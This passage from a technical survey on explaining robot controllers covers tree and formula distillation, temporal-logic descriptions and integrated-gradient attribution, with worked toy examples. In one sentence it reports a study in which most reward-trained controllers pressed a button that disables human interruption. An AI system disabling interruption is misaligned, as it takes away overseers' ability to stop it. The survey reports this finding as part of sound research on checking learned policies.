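Pong has three actions, but most robots need continuously varying forces or speeds, and a plain tree can output only as many different values as it has leaves. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) examines how this limit affects control of a simulated inverted pendulum, a pole hinged on a cart. Al-Tamari and Kadour used an algorithm called TD3 to train the neural controller, which applies any force between −3 and 3. They added random noise to its actions while recording, to collect examples of recovery. They also gave the tree an extra input, "pole urgency", which is the pole's angle plus a constant times its angular velocity. One split on this sum draws a sloping boundary that would otherwise take a staircase of splits. In the toy controller, b − 2d would do the same for near obstacles. As with predicates,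 someone has to know the task well enough to supply the right combination.

The tree, which had at most seven levels, kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs, the same success rate as the network. But the network held the pole almost still with small, smooth corrections, while the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and right, and the pole swung back and forth around the upright position. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that such chattering could wear out real hardware. Their figure for the swing, about ±0.5 radians, cannot be right, because a run counts as failed beyond 0.209 radians. They also do not report how often the force changes direction. Still, their plots clearly show the difference in behaviour, which the success rate does not measure.

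#### Linear model trees

A linear model tree puts a weighted sum of the inputs in each leaf instead of a fixed value, so its output can vary smoothly. Two leaves are enough to reproduce the toy controller exactly. If d is below 1, w = b − 2d + 2, and otherwise w = b. A plain tree would need infinitely many leaves to match the controller exactly.

Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, applied the idea to a simulated vessel. Its neural controller takes nine inputs, such as the distance to the berth and the vessel's speed, and sets the forces of three thrusters and the angles of two of them. The hardest part was getting enough data from the regions where the network's output is far from linear. Gjærum and colleagues started with random states, then repeatedly used the tree to control the vessel and added samples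 from runs that failed.

The final tree had 681 leaves, between 5 and 15 levels deep. Over 1,000 runs, its average error was 7.6% to 9.3% of each command's range. For one of the main thrusters, with a range of −70 to 100 kilonewtons, the average error was about 16 kilonewtons. The largest errors came far from the harbour, where the tree's commands followed the network's but were noisier.

In this design, the network steers the vessel while the tree runs alongside to explain the network's commands. For each command, the tree outputs each input's share, which is the input's value times its coefficient, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all such products. When the two models' commands differ, the shares explain the tree's command, which the vessel did not carry out.

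The shares can mislead even when the tree is exact. When d = 0.4 and b = 0.3, the obstacle adds 1.2 to the toy robot's turn rate and makes it swerve left. In the leaf for near obstacles, the products are 0.3 for the bearing and −0.8 for the distance, so the shares are 27% and −73%. The negative share wrongly suggests that the obstacle pushes the robot right. This happens because the formula leaves out the constant 2, which in effect means comparing the actual distance with a distance of zero, when the natural comparison is with a clear path.

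#### Boosted trees and formulas

*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion* (Acero and Li, 2024) compares three kinds of surrogate on a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with twelve joints. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. An explainable boosting machine does the same, but limits the sum to functions of one or two inputs so that a person can plot and inspect each one. Symbolic regression searches for a formula by starting with random expressions and recombining the best ones over many generations, while penalising or forbidding expressions that are too long.

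Plain DAgger produced unstable gaits, so Acero and Li let the network and the surrogate share control. The network chose every action at first, then every second one, then every third, down to one in eight. This procedure took ten minutes of simulated walking per gait, compared with 205 hours for training each network. The table gives the R² score on held-out data, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate no better than always giving the average command.

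| Surrogate | Walk | Trot | Pace | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.975 | 0.954 |
| Explainable boosting | 0.979 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.964 |
| Symbolic regression | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.656 |

Both kinds of boosted model could keep the robot walking on their own for a full test, but the formulas lasted no more than a couple of gait cycles. The formulas did well as long as the network chose every second action, sometimes even better than the network alone. In walking and trotting, their performance fell quickly once the network chose fewer than one action in six, because its corrections were no longer frequent enough to hide their errors.

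A formula is the most compact explanation when it fits. Symbolic regression could in principle recover the toy controller's w = b + 2·max(0, 1 − d) exactly, but only if "max" is among the operations it may use. Acero and Li allowed addition, subtraction, multiplication, squares, cubes, sine and the S-shaped function tanh, so a search limited to those operations could only approximate the toy formula. Their formulas had up to 90 terms and would have been hard to read even if they had worked.

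### Size and fidelity

Larger trees usually match the controller better, but with diminishing returns. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained simulated drones to find targets on a 20-by-20 grid while sending one another short messages. They fitted a tree to each drone's network using 100,000 recorded decisions. For teams of five, fidelity on held-out decisions was 91.2% with ten levels, 95.4% with twelve and 97.9% with fifteen. Going from fifteen levels to twenty increased the number of internal nodes from about 1,800 to about 4,200 but raised fidelity to only 98.3%.

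The choice of inputs made a bigger difference. A fifteen-level tree reached 78.2% with only the 14 numbers that a drone observes. Farooq and Iqbal reached 97.9% by using 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of identical messages received.

They used the trees to calculate the probability of events such as collisions over a whole run. In theory, 97.9% fidelity guarantees almost nothing about these probabilities. If the tree and the network differ in 2.1% of decisions and a run has 200 steps, the worst-case bound on the network's collision probability is 4.2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. In practice, the trees gave a collision probability of 0.3%, close to the 0.2% measured by running the networks. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells. The gap was larger for the probability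 of finding all the targets, which was 43.8% for the trees and 48.2% for the networks, because most disagreements occurred where several drones were in communication range.

Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured fidelity over the whole state space instead of on logged states. MountainCar has only two inputs, so they could compare the network and the trees at every point of a 100 by 100 grid. Agreement rose with every level they added to the trees, up to the maximum of nine. Trees with seven or more levels also matched or slightly beat the network's reward, using at least 330 adjustable numbers compared with the network's 1,419. But in runs from 400 starting states, the difference between the tree's and the network's outcomes grew slightly with depth, even though they agreed in more states.

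More nodes can even mean lower fidelity. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a neural controller that reconfigures power-grid substations. A tree with 100 leaves chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. A random forest, which combines the outputs of 100 larger trees, had 190,628 nodes but did so in only 63.3%. Dmitruka and Freivalds suspect that the training labels caused this, because they drew three per state at random from the network's action probabilities. The small tree may have learned the most common action, while the forest averaged the inconsistent labels.

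#### Pruning

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, started from a large tree and cut it down. They first distilled ten standard controllers into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. The table shows the average reward per run for five of them.

| Task | Neural controller | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
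| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (a two-legged walker) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees earn about as much reward as the neural networks on simple tasks, but only about half as much on the two running and walking robots. Bastani and colleagues reached 96% of their network's reward on the half-cheetah, but their tree was several times larger and their network was much weaker. The LunarLander tree earns more reward than the network it imitates, so the two must behave differently.

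The pruning program runs the tree, counts the visits to each node and removes the least-visited nodes in batches. If the reward drops too far, the program restores the batch and tries each half separately, because a node that the robot rarely needs may be the one that prevents a crash. In CartPole, a final step cut the tree from eight leaves to six with no loss. In LunarLander with continuous thrust, reward fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 155 with 120, then rose to 206 with 32. Individual runs varied by about 100 points or more either way, so part of this pattern may be chance. The program checks only the reward, not the pruned tree's fidelity to the network.

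### Does a tree with thousands of leaves explain anything?

Gjærum and colleagues distinguish between a model that a person can work through as a whole and one whose individual parts a person can understand. Their 681-leaf tree is understandable only in parts. A follow-up, *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2022), also describes it as far too large to work through, but describes smaller parts of it as readable. The drones' trees are similar. Nobody will read 1,800 nodes, but any single decision involves at most fifteen of them, and Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors look at subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions. Large trees can therefore explain single actions, and software can check them exhaustively, but they do not give a person an overview of the policy. Size is also only a rough guide to readability. Ringer and Tokic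 point out that a larger tree with familiar inputs may be easier to read than a smaller one with obscure inputs, though they did not test readability on people.

A more serious problem is that different surrogates of the same network imply different reasons for its actions. Li and colleagues distilled a controller for a commercial fighting game into two trees. The network scored 194 points, the tree trained by plain imitation scored 188, and the tree trained by their own method scored 195. For attack moves, the imitation tree relied most on basic inputs such as the distance to the opponent, while the other relied most on the stages of a combination attack. Li and colleagues find the second account more reasonable, but they judged only its plausibility and did not test which inputs the network uses. Acero and Li likewise found that their two kinds of boosted model ranked the robot's inputs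 differently, even though both matched the network's commands closely.

### Having a language model phrase one path

A path through a decision tree is a list of conditions, which a language model can turn into ordinary prose. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) distil a policy into a tree with DAgger, then use a template to convert the path for a given state into text. They give this text to a language model with a description of the task and some worked examples.

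They tested the method on a simulated search-and-rescue task with 20 rooms, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. They wrote the robots' behaviour by hand so that they would know the true reasons for each action. "Rescue" robots deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them, while "search" robots explore every room first. An expert then checked GPT-4's explanations. Each percentage in the table comes from 20 cases. In "ambiguous" cases, both behaviours lead to the same action now but to different actions in the next step.

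| Behaviour | Situation | Strategy correct (%) | Exact goal correct (%) | Next action correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Goal several steps away | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| Rescue | Goal one step away | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Rescue | Ambiguous | 90 | 85 | 85 |
| Search | Goal several steps away | 90 | 25 | 95 |
| Search | Goal one step away | 100 | 70 | 80 |
| Search | Ambiguous | 90 | 35 | 90 |

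The explanations usually identify the strategy but often name the wrong room as a search robot's goal. The last column shows how often GPT-4 could predict the robot's next action from its own explanation. The 40% arises because the path contains only the conditions behind the current action, which give little information about what comes next once that action achieves the goal.

The path matters most when a robot behaves unexpectedly. For search robots in ambiguous situations, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 18 of 20 cases when it received the path. It never did so when it received a sample of logged states and actions instead, or no information about the behaviour. Without the path, it answered that the robot was trying to rescue someone, as most people would assume.

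Explanations from paths also contained far fewer invented details than the others, but they still contained some, and readers are unlikely to notice them. When 29 participants marked the statements they thought were false, their marks had no significant relationship to the actual errors.

These error rates apply to hand-written behaviours that are easy to state in words. With a neural controller, the tree's own mistakes add to these errors, and the language model cannot detect them. Zhang and colleagues expect the method to work better for high-level actions, such as going to the kitchen, than for streams of velocity commands. Their trees cannot take camera images as input.

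*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier version of the method, which lets users ask follow-up questions, such as what the robot would do if a room contained rubble. The language model has to guess the answer because the path it receives leaves out the branches the robot did not take. Running the full tree on the altered state would give the surrogate's exact answer, and querying the controller would show what the robot would actually do.

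## Can rules describe behaviour that unfolds over time?

The rules and trees described so far give the action for a single moment. A rule such as "Turn left when an obstacle is near" does not specify whether the robot ever reaches its goal, how long it takes, or how close it comes to the obstacle. In a walking robot, the same knee angle can occur while the leg swings forward and while it pushes back, so a rule based on knee angle alone treats the two movements as the same.

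The toy controller has no memory, so its turn rate depends only on the current values of d and b. But whether the robot keeps 0.5 m away from obstacles also depends on its speed and where the obstacles are. A statement about a whole run therefore describes the controller and its surroundings together.

### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules about behaviour over time. It compares measured values with thresholds, joins the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for time such as "always" and "eventually", which can carry a deadline. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives the example of a two-armed robot whose right arm should stay on its own side of the table unless the left arm drops the spatula, in which case the right arm should pick it up within ten seconds.

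A rule about behaviour over time might require the robot to "always stay at least 0.5 m from the obstacle, and eventually come within 0.3 m of the goal". The table shows the margin by which the robot meets or misses each threshold during one run.

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to obstacle (m) | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Obstacle margin (m) | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
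| Distance to goal (m) | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Goal margin (m) | −2.2 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

"Always" takes the smallest margin over the run, which is 0.2. "Eventually" takes the largest, which is 0.1. "And" takes the smaller of these two results, so the whole requirement has a value of 0.1, called the robustness. A positive value means the run meets the requirement, here with 0.1 m to spare. If the robot had to reach the goal by step 3, the robustness would be −0.2, and the run would fail.

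Robustness is useful for comparing controllers that succeed equally often. *SPECOLA* (2026), a tool for evaluating simulated robots, uses it to show how such controllers differ and to pick out the runs worth watching.

*Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) added weights that rank the clauses by importance. In the simple version in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025), "and" multiplies each clause's robustness by its weight before taking the minimum. Suppose one run comes 0.1 m too close to the obstacle but reaches the goal, while another stays far enough from the obstacle but stops 0.1 m short of the goal. Without weights, both score −0.1. With a weight of 3 on the obstacle clause and 1 on the goal clause, the first run scores −0.3 and the second still scores −0.1. Both runs still fail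 because positive weights don't change the sign of a score.

### Learning a formula from runs

In these examples, a person writes the formula and a program checks the robot against it. *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran, 2026) instead presents a program, TLNet, that takes a trained controller's runs and searches for a weighted formula that describes them.

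A formula that is true of everything would fit those runs perfectly, so TLNet also needs runs that the formula should exclude. Yuasa and colleagues recorded 500 runs of the trained controller and 500 of a robot moving at random, and kept a fifth of them for testing. (*Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022) avoids the need for such runs by looking for a description of limited size that accepts every recorded run and as little else as possible.)

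Every TLNet formula has the form "eventually (task) and always (constraint)", with equal weight on the two halves. The formula is itself a small neural network whose adjustable settings are the weights on the predicates. The network receives each predicate's margin at every time step and outputs the formula's robustness. Training pushes this output above zero for the controller's runs and below zero for the random ones. The procedure has three steps:

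1. Filter the predicates. For each one, the program computes the share of runs in which it holds throughout, part of the time, or never. If these three shares are nearly the same for the controller and the random robot (a cosine similarity of at least 0.99), the program discards the predicate.
2. Train the network, with penalties for using the same predicate in both halves of the formula or repeating it within one half.
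3. Remove the predicate with the smallest weight, rescale the rest and train again. The program repeats this 20 to 34 times, depending on the task, but stops early if either half is down to one predicate.

The pruning matters most. In one task, leaving it out cut accuracy from 95% to 78%.

#### Results on three simulated robots

In the first task, a trained blue agent plays capture-the-flag on a grid against a red agent with a hand-written strategy. In the second, a robot arm pushes a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle. In the third, a wheeled robot drives to a goal while another robot chases it. Yuasa and colleagues trained TLNet ten times per controller, and the table gives the most frequent formula, with weights in brackets where a clause has two parts. Accuracy is the average share of test runs that the formulas correctly assign to the controller or the random robot.

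| Task | Eventually | Always | Frequency (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, red attacks the flag | blue at red's flag | blue at red's flag (0.30) or red not at blue's flag (0.70) | 60 | 95 |
| Same, no reward for killing red | blue at red's flag | blue at red's flag (0.31) or red not at blue's flag (0.69) | 80 | 95 |
| Flag, red attacks the flag or fights | blue at red's flag | blue at red's flag (0.44) or red not at blue's flag (0.56) | 60 | 87 |
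| Flag, red patrols | blue at red's flag | blue at red's flag (0.52) or red not in blue's territory (0.48) | 70 | 95 |
| Pushing a block | block at target | gripper at block (0.41) or block at target (0.59) | 100 | 99 |
| Driving to a goal | robot at goal | robot not touching the chaser | 70 | 97 |

Three earlier methods came within two percentage points of TLNet's accuracy on every task, but their formulas were often less useful. NN-TLI needed 14 conditions to describe a flag controller that TLNet described with three. STONE, which keeps only the largest weights, usually lost one of the two clauses. The third method, which used decision trees, often produced clauses that did not fit the task.

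Yuasa and colleagues propose three measures of these differences. Conciseness is 1 divided by the number of predicates in a clause, averaged over the two clauses. Consistency is the share of the ten trainings that produced the most common version of a clause, divided by the number of different versions. If eight trainings give one version and two give another, consistency is 0.8/2 = 0.4. Strictness rises with each "and" and falls with each "or", because a formula with many alternatives is easy to satisfy. TLNet scored highest on conciseness in nearly every task and was at or near the top on strictness, but the decision trees were sometimes more consistent.

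The scoring partly favours TLNet's own format. STONE's formula for the wheeled robot is just "eventually at the goal", but it loses half of its conciseness score because it has no "always" clause. The published conciseness values also do not match the definition. All ten training runs on the pushing task gave the formula in the table, which should score (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75, but the paper reports 0.42. Counting one extra predicate in each clause would give that value.

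#### How literally to take "always"

TLNet replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth averages, which make training more stable. For "and" and "always", the robustness is

r = Σ wᵢrᵢe^(−rᵢ/σ) / Σ wᵢe^(−rᵢ/σ)

where rᵢ are the individual margins, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, wᵢ are the weights, and σ is 0.5. Low margins count more than high ones, but they do not decide the result alone. If a robot has a margin of 0.2 for 99 steps and −1 for one step, the true minimum is −1, but this formula gives about +0.08. The run would pass as "always" meeting a condition that it clearly broke once.

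This probably explains an odd result on the pushing task. Yuasa and colleagues ran STONE on the same network design, and it produced the formula "the block is always at the target". They point out that no run can satisfy this formula, yet its accuracy was 97%. In these formulas, "always" seems to mean something closer to "for most of the run".

#### Conditions that the formula misses

TLNet's formula for the pushing task leaves out the rule that the gripper should not touch the obstacle. Yuasa and colleagues suggest this is because the gripper rarely touched it in the recorded runs. When a randomly moving arm also seldom hits the obstacle, the rule does not help to distinguish its runs from the trained controller's. A TLNet formula describes how the controller differs from a random robot, so it can omit a safety rule that both happen to follow. Generating the comparison runs from the controller's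 least likely action at every step, instead of random actions, made no significant difference in the one flag task where Yuasa and colleagues tried it.

The weights are also hard to interpret. Yuasa and colleagues attribute the higher weight on defending the flag in the first row (0.70, against 0.56 in the third) to a more defensive blue agent. But the clause also depends on the position of the red agent, which behaves differently in the two tasks.

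They did not test the formulas on people. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, some with training in formal methods, whether signal temporal logic constraints would keep an agent in a capture-the-flag game safe and let it complete its task. On average, participants were right 45% of the time. A short formula is easier to read than a long one, but this result gives little reason to assume that readers will see what the formula implies.

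### Movement phases in a running robot

"Always" and "eventually" don't describe running well, because running repeats a sequence of movements. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matsuki and Sato, 2026) looks for this sequence in a controller for the half-cheetah, the simulated two-legged runner used in earlier tests of decision trees. The controller takes 17 numbers and returns six joint torques.

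They recorded five runs of 1,000 steps and used UMAP, a method that places similar states near each other on a flat map. They then grouped the points into clusters, trying every number of clusters from 2 to 20, and kept the number that made the next cluster easiest to predict. Their measure of unpredictability for a cluster i is its entropy,

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log p(j|i)

where p(j|i) is the share of steps from cluster i that lead to cluster j. The overall score averages Hᵢ over all clusters, weighted by how often the robot visits them. It was lowest with ten clusters, which Yasui and colleagues interpret as phases of the gait.

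In phase 0, the robot is in the air with its legs spread. It lands on the front leg in phase 1, pulls the rear leg in during phases 2 and 3, leans back in phase 4 and takes off again in phase 5. It then returns to phase 0 in 276 of 546 steps and goes to phase 6 in another 244, so the entropy of phase 5 is high, about 0.87. In phase 6, the robot leans further back, lands on its rear leg or both legs, and jumps again before returning to phase 0. Phase 7 has an entropy of only about 0.03 because it leads to phase 8 in 250 of 251 cases. Only about 5% of all steps stay in the same phase, so most of these phases last a single time step.

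To explain the torques, Yasui and colleagues fitted an explainable boosting machine to each phase, the kind of surrogate that Acero and Li fitted to whole gaits. The R² scores ranged from 0.61, when the front leg landed, to 0.90 in phase 5. The most important inputs changed from phase to phase. For example, body height mattered most in the air, while the speed at which the body was tipping forward or back mattered when the robot leaned back.

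They then fitted separate models to the phase 5 states that led to phase 0 and those that led to phase 6. Tipping speed influenced the torques much more in the second group. An average over the whole run would probably hide this, because tipping speed matters so much only briefly.

Yasui and colleagues conclude that the controller switches between the two sequences based on this speed. Their evidence does not establish this, because the models predict torques, not the next phase. A body tipping backwards quickly may lean further back whatever the controller does. Changing only the tipping speed in the simulator during phase 5 would show whether it determines the next phase. The clusters come from the robot's body positions and speeds, not from activity inside the network, so they do not show that the network represents phases. The study covers one controller on one simulated robot.

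### Behaviour graphs

*Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to real robot arms, whose tasks end in success or failure. The controller's network converts each observation into numbers. The method averages these numbers over short windows of time and groups the windows into a chosen number of behaviours. Each behaviour becomes a node in a graph, and arrows show how often one behaviour leads to another, or to success or failure. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, writes a caption for each node from sample pictures. Users can click on a node or an arrow to watch the matching video clips.

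The graph also gives each behaviour's success rate, which is the share of runs including that behaviour that succeeded. If 40 runs include "grasp the bowl" and 10 of them succeed, the success rate is 25%. Common behaviours with low success rates are good targets for new demonstrations.

Combining many runs in one graph can create sequences that never occurred. Suppose half the runs go from behaviour A to C and succeed, while the other half go from B to C and fail. In the graph, C leads to success half the time, so the path from A through C to failure has an apparent probability of 25%, although no run took it. The error comes from assuming that what happens next depends only on the current behaviour. As an alternative, Bauer and colleagues offer a tree that keeps different histories separate, but it grows with every new order of behaviours.

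#### The user study

Eighteen people each analysed 60 recorded runs of three tasks on a real robot arm: setting a table, preparing a tray and cooking. They had to decide which extra demonstrations would most improve the controller. They used a graph for one of the first two tasks and a video browser for the other. For the third task they could choose either display, and sixteen chose the graph.

Bauer and colleagues had already collected 30 extra demonstrations for each possible choice, retrained the controller on them and measured its success rate. This let them compare each participant's choice with the best one available. The table shows the estimated effect of using the graph instead of videos. The ratings run from 0 to 100, and the ranges are 95% credible intervals.

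| Outcome | Difference with the graph | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of time pressure | −26.1 | −38.4 to −14.0 |
| Effort | −22.9 | −37.7 to −7.8 |
| Confidence in the choice | +2.5 | −9.8 to +15.5 |
| Success rate lost by not making the best choice (percentage points) | +0.9 | −6.1 to +8.5 |

The graph made the work easier but did not lead to better decisions. None of the possible choices in the cooking task improved the controller significantly, so that task could hardly have shown a difference in decisions.

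It is less clear how well the nodes match real stages of a task. Bauer and colleagues compared the graph's segments with boundaries estimated from when the gripper opened and closed. With their usual settings, the F1 score was only 0.16, although the test was strict and gripper movements are a rough guide to where stages begin and end. The user also chooses the number of behaviours, and a different number gives a different graph of the same runs.

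### Many formulas fit the same runs

The run in the first table satisfies the rule "always stay at least 0.5 m from the obstacle", and it still does if the limit is 0.6 m or 0.7 m. None of these limits appears in the toy controller, whose only distance threshold is the 1 m at which it starts to swerve.

A more serious case appears in TLNet's comparison with earlier methods, for the flag controller that faces a patrolling opponent. In TLNet's formulas the task is to reach the red flag (95% accuracy), while STONE's formula is only "eventually the red agent is defeated" (94%). Both events are presumably common in the controller's runs and rare in random ones, so either is enough to tell the two sets apart. The decision tree's formula also has 95% accuracy, but in it the blue agent never reaches the red flag, so it may describe the random runs instead.

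Conversely, different training objectives can lead to nearly the same formula. The first two rows of TLNet's results come from controllers trained with and without a reward for killing the red agent, and their formulas are almost identical. Yuasa and colleagues argue that this is correct, because the blue agent has to stop its attacker to win in either case. The formulas describe what the controllers do, but a reader couldn't tell from them which reward each controller was trained with.

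In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) studied this gap by training controllers with different rewards and checking them against the same formulas. In one office task, the robot collects coffee and mail in either order and delivers them. Some controllers received a reward for satisfying the formula, and others received only the ordinary task reward. All of them satisfied the formula every time and earned the same task reward. In another task, however, 47 of 50 controllers trained on the task reward alone pressed a button that disables human interruption, which the formula forbids.

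A clause can also be true because its condition never arises. "If the obstacle comes within 0.3 m, stop within a second" holds for every run in which the robot stays further away, whether or not it would have stopped. Bacchiani tests for this by making the required response impossible and checking whether the run still satisfies the formula. If it does, the clause played no part in that run. In a version of the standard Taxi task, every trained controller avoided the situation that would have required a maintenance visit, so the runs gave no evidence about whether the controllers would make one.

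Random runs can be much less informative than runs chosen to distinguish between candidate formulas. The method in Roy and Huang's *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) keeps every formula up to a certain size that fits a set of labelled runs, then constructs a new run on which two of the formulas disagree. A teacher who knows the intended behaviour labels the new run as acceptable or not, which eliminates at least one formula. In four simulated environments, with a program acting as the teacher, the method needed an average of 2.5 more labels after ten initial runs to find the right formula. A less thorough version, which compared its current formula with only three others per round, settled on a wrong formula 135 times in these environments. Testing each of those formulas on up to 300 random runs exposed the mistake in only 21 cases.

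Some different formulas are true of exactly the same possible runs. In Taxi, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually pick up the passenger and then deliver" are equivalent, because delivery is impossible without a pickup.

An analyst explaining a trained controller has no teacher to say what the controller should do, because its runs show only what it does. But the analyst can choose starting states in which two formulas predict different behaviour. For the patrolling opponent, the analyst could place the blue agent next to an undefended red flag and the red agent far away. If the blue agent takes the flag and ignores the red agent, "eventually the red agent is defeated" is false for that run, however well it fitted the original 500 runs.

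## How does integrated gradients divide credit among a robot's sensors?

Rules, trees and formulas describe what a controller does across many states. An attribution method instead scores how much each input contributed to a single output, such as the turn rate, in a single state. The simplest method uses only the gradient, and its failure on the toy controller shows why integrated gradients needs a baseline.

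### The plain gradient

The gradient for distance, written ∂w/∂d, is the rate at which the turn rate w changes as the distance d changes. In the toy controller, this gradient is −2 when the obstacle is nearer than 1 m, so moving the obstacle 1 cm closer adds 0.02 to the turn rate. The gradient is zero when the obstacle is beyond 1 m. The gradient for the goal's bearing is always 1.

With the obstacle at 1.5 m and the goal at b = 0.3, the gradients are 0 for distance and 1 for bearing. Distance still matters, because w would be 1.3 instead of 0.3 if the obstacle were at 0.5 m. The obstacle's distance keeps the robot from swerving, but the gradient doesn't show this because it measures only the effect of tiny changes. The gradient for distance is also the same whether the obstacle is at 0.9 m, where it adds 0.2 to the turn rate, or at 0.1 m, where it adds 1.8.

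Gradients are still a reasonable measure of how the controller would react to a small change. *Immersive Explainability* (de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues, 2025) used them on a wheeled robot whose controller receives 15 distances from a lidar, a laser range sensor. If the gradient of forward speed with respect to one of these distances is positive, the robot would drive faster with more open space in that direction. Most of the lidar gradients were positive or close to zero, as expected of a robot that slows down near obstacles.

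### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed comparing the actual input x with a baseline x′ and collecting the gradients along the straight line between them. The score for input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the output to explain and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In words, the score is the change in the input multiplied by the average gradient along the line.

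Take the first state in the toy log, with d = 0.5, b = 0.2 and w = 1.2. A natural baseline is a clear path with the goal straight ahead, d = 2 and b = 0, where w is 0. The calculation is:

1. The distance changes by 0.5 − 2 = −1.5.
2. Its gradient is 0 for the first two thirds of the line, until the obstacle is 1 m away, and −2 for the last third. The average is −2/3.
3. The score for distance is −1.5 × −2/3 = +1.0.
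4. The bearing changes by 0.2 and its gradient is always 1, so its score is +0.2.

The obstacle therefore accounts for 1.0 of the turn and the goal for 0.2, which matches the two terms of the controller's formula.

Many programs use a baseline of all zeros by default. With d = 0 and b = 0, the distance changes by +0.5 and its gradient is −2 all along the line, so its score is −1.0. Bearing still gets +0.2. The sign for distance has reversed because a distance of zero means the robot is touching the obstacle, where the controller turns left at w = 2. With half a metre of space, the robot swerves less than that. Both scores are correct, but someone who sees only a distance score of −1.0 will probably conclude that the obstacle pushes the robot to the right. The shares from the linear model tree were misleading for the same reason.

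The credit given to distance at 1.5 m also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of d = 0.5 and the same bearing, distance gets −1.0, which correctly explains why the robot is not swerving. With the clear-path baseline, distance gets 0 because the robot would do the same if nothing were ahead.

A computer usually approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

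Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5%, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. With the clear-path baseline and ten points, four of the points lie within 1 m of the obstacle, so distance gets +1.2 instead of +1.0. Its credit falls to +1.08 with 25 points and +1.02 with 100.

### The axioms

An attribution may look wrong because the method is bad or because the network really does rely on odd inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that separated these cases, so they argued from axioms, which are properties that any attribution should have. We write Aᵢ for the score of input i.

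- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ only in input i, and the outputs differ, then input i gets a nonzero score. In symbols, if xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every j ≠ i and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then Aᵢ ≠ 0.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that always give the same output get the same scores. If F(x) = G(x) for every x, then Aᵢ for F equals Aᵢ for G.
- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference in output, Σᵢ Aᵢ = F(x) − F(x′).

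The plain gradient violates sensitivity when the obstacle moves from 0.5 m to 1.5 m, because the turn rate falls by 1.0 but the gradient at 1.5 m is zero. Integrated gradients satisfies all three axioms. Implementation invariance matters because different weights can produce the same behaviour, as in the toy network, and changing the weights without changing the robot's behaviour should not change the explanation.

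Completeness provides a quick check because the scores should add up to the controller's output for the actual readings minus its output for the baseline. They do for both the clear-path baseline (1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 − 0) and the all-zero baseline (−1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 − 2). Approximating the integral with only ten points gives clear-path scores that add up to 1.4 instead of 1.2, so the analyst should use more points. The check can reveal errors in the integral but not a poor baseline, since both baselines pass.

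Sundararajan and colleagues also cite a proof that only methods that collect gradients along a path from the baseline to the input satisfy implementation invariance, completeness and two further axioms. One requires a score of zero for any input that never affects the output. The other, linearity, requires that if an output is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. The straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. However, integrated gradients is not the only method with all these properties, because an average over several paths can have them too.

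### Choosing a baseline

The table gives the scores for the same state, d = 0.5 and b = 0.2, with four baselines.

| Baseline | Turn rate at baseline | Distance | Bearing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear path (d = 2, b = 0) | 0 | +1.0 | +0.2 | 1.2 |
| All zeros (d = 0, b = 0) | 2 | −1.0 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
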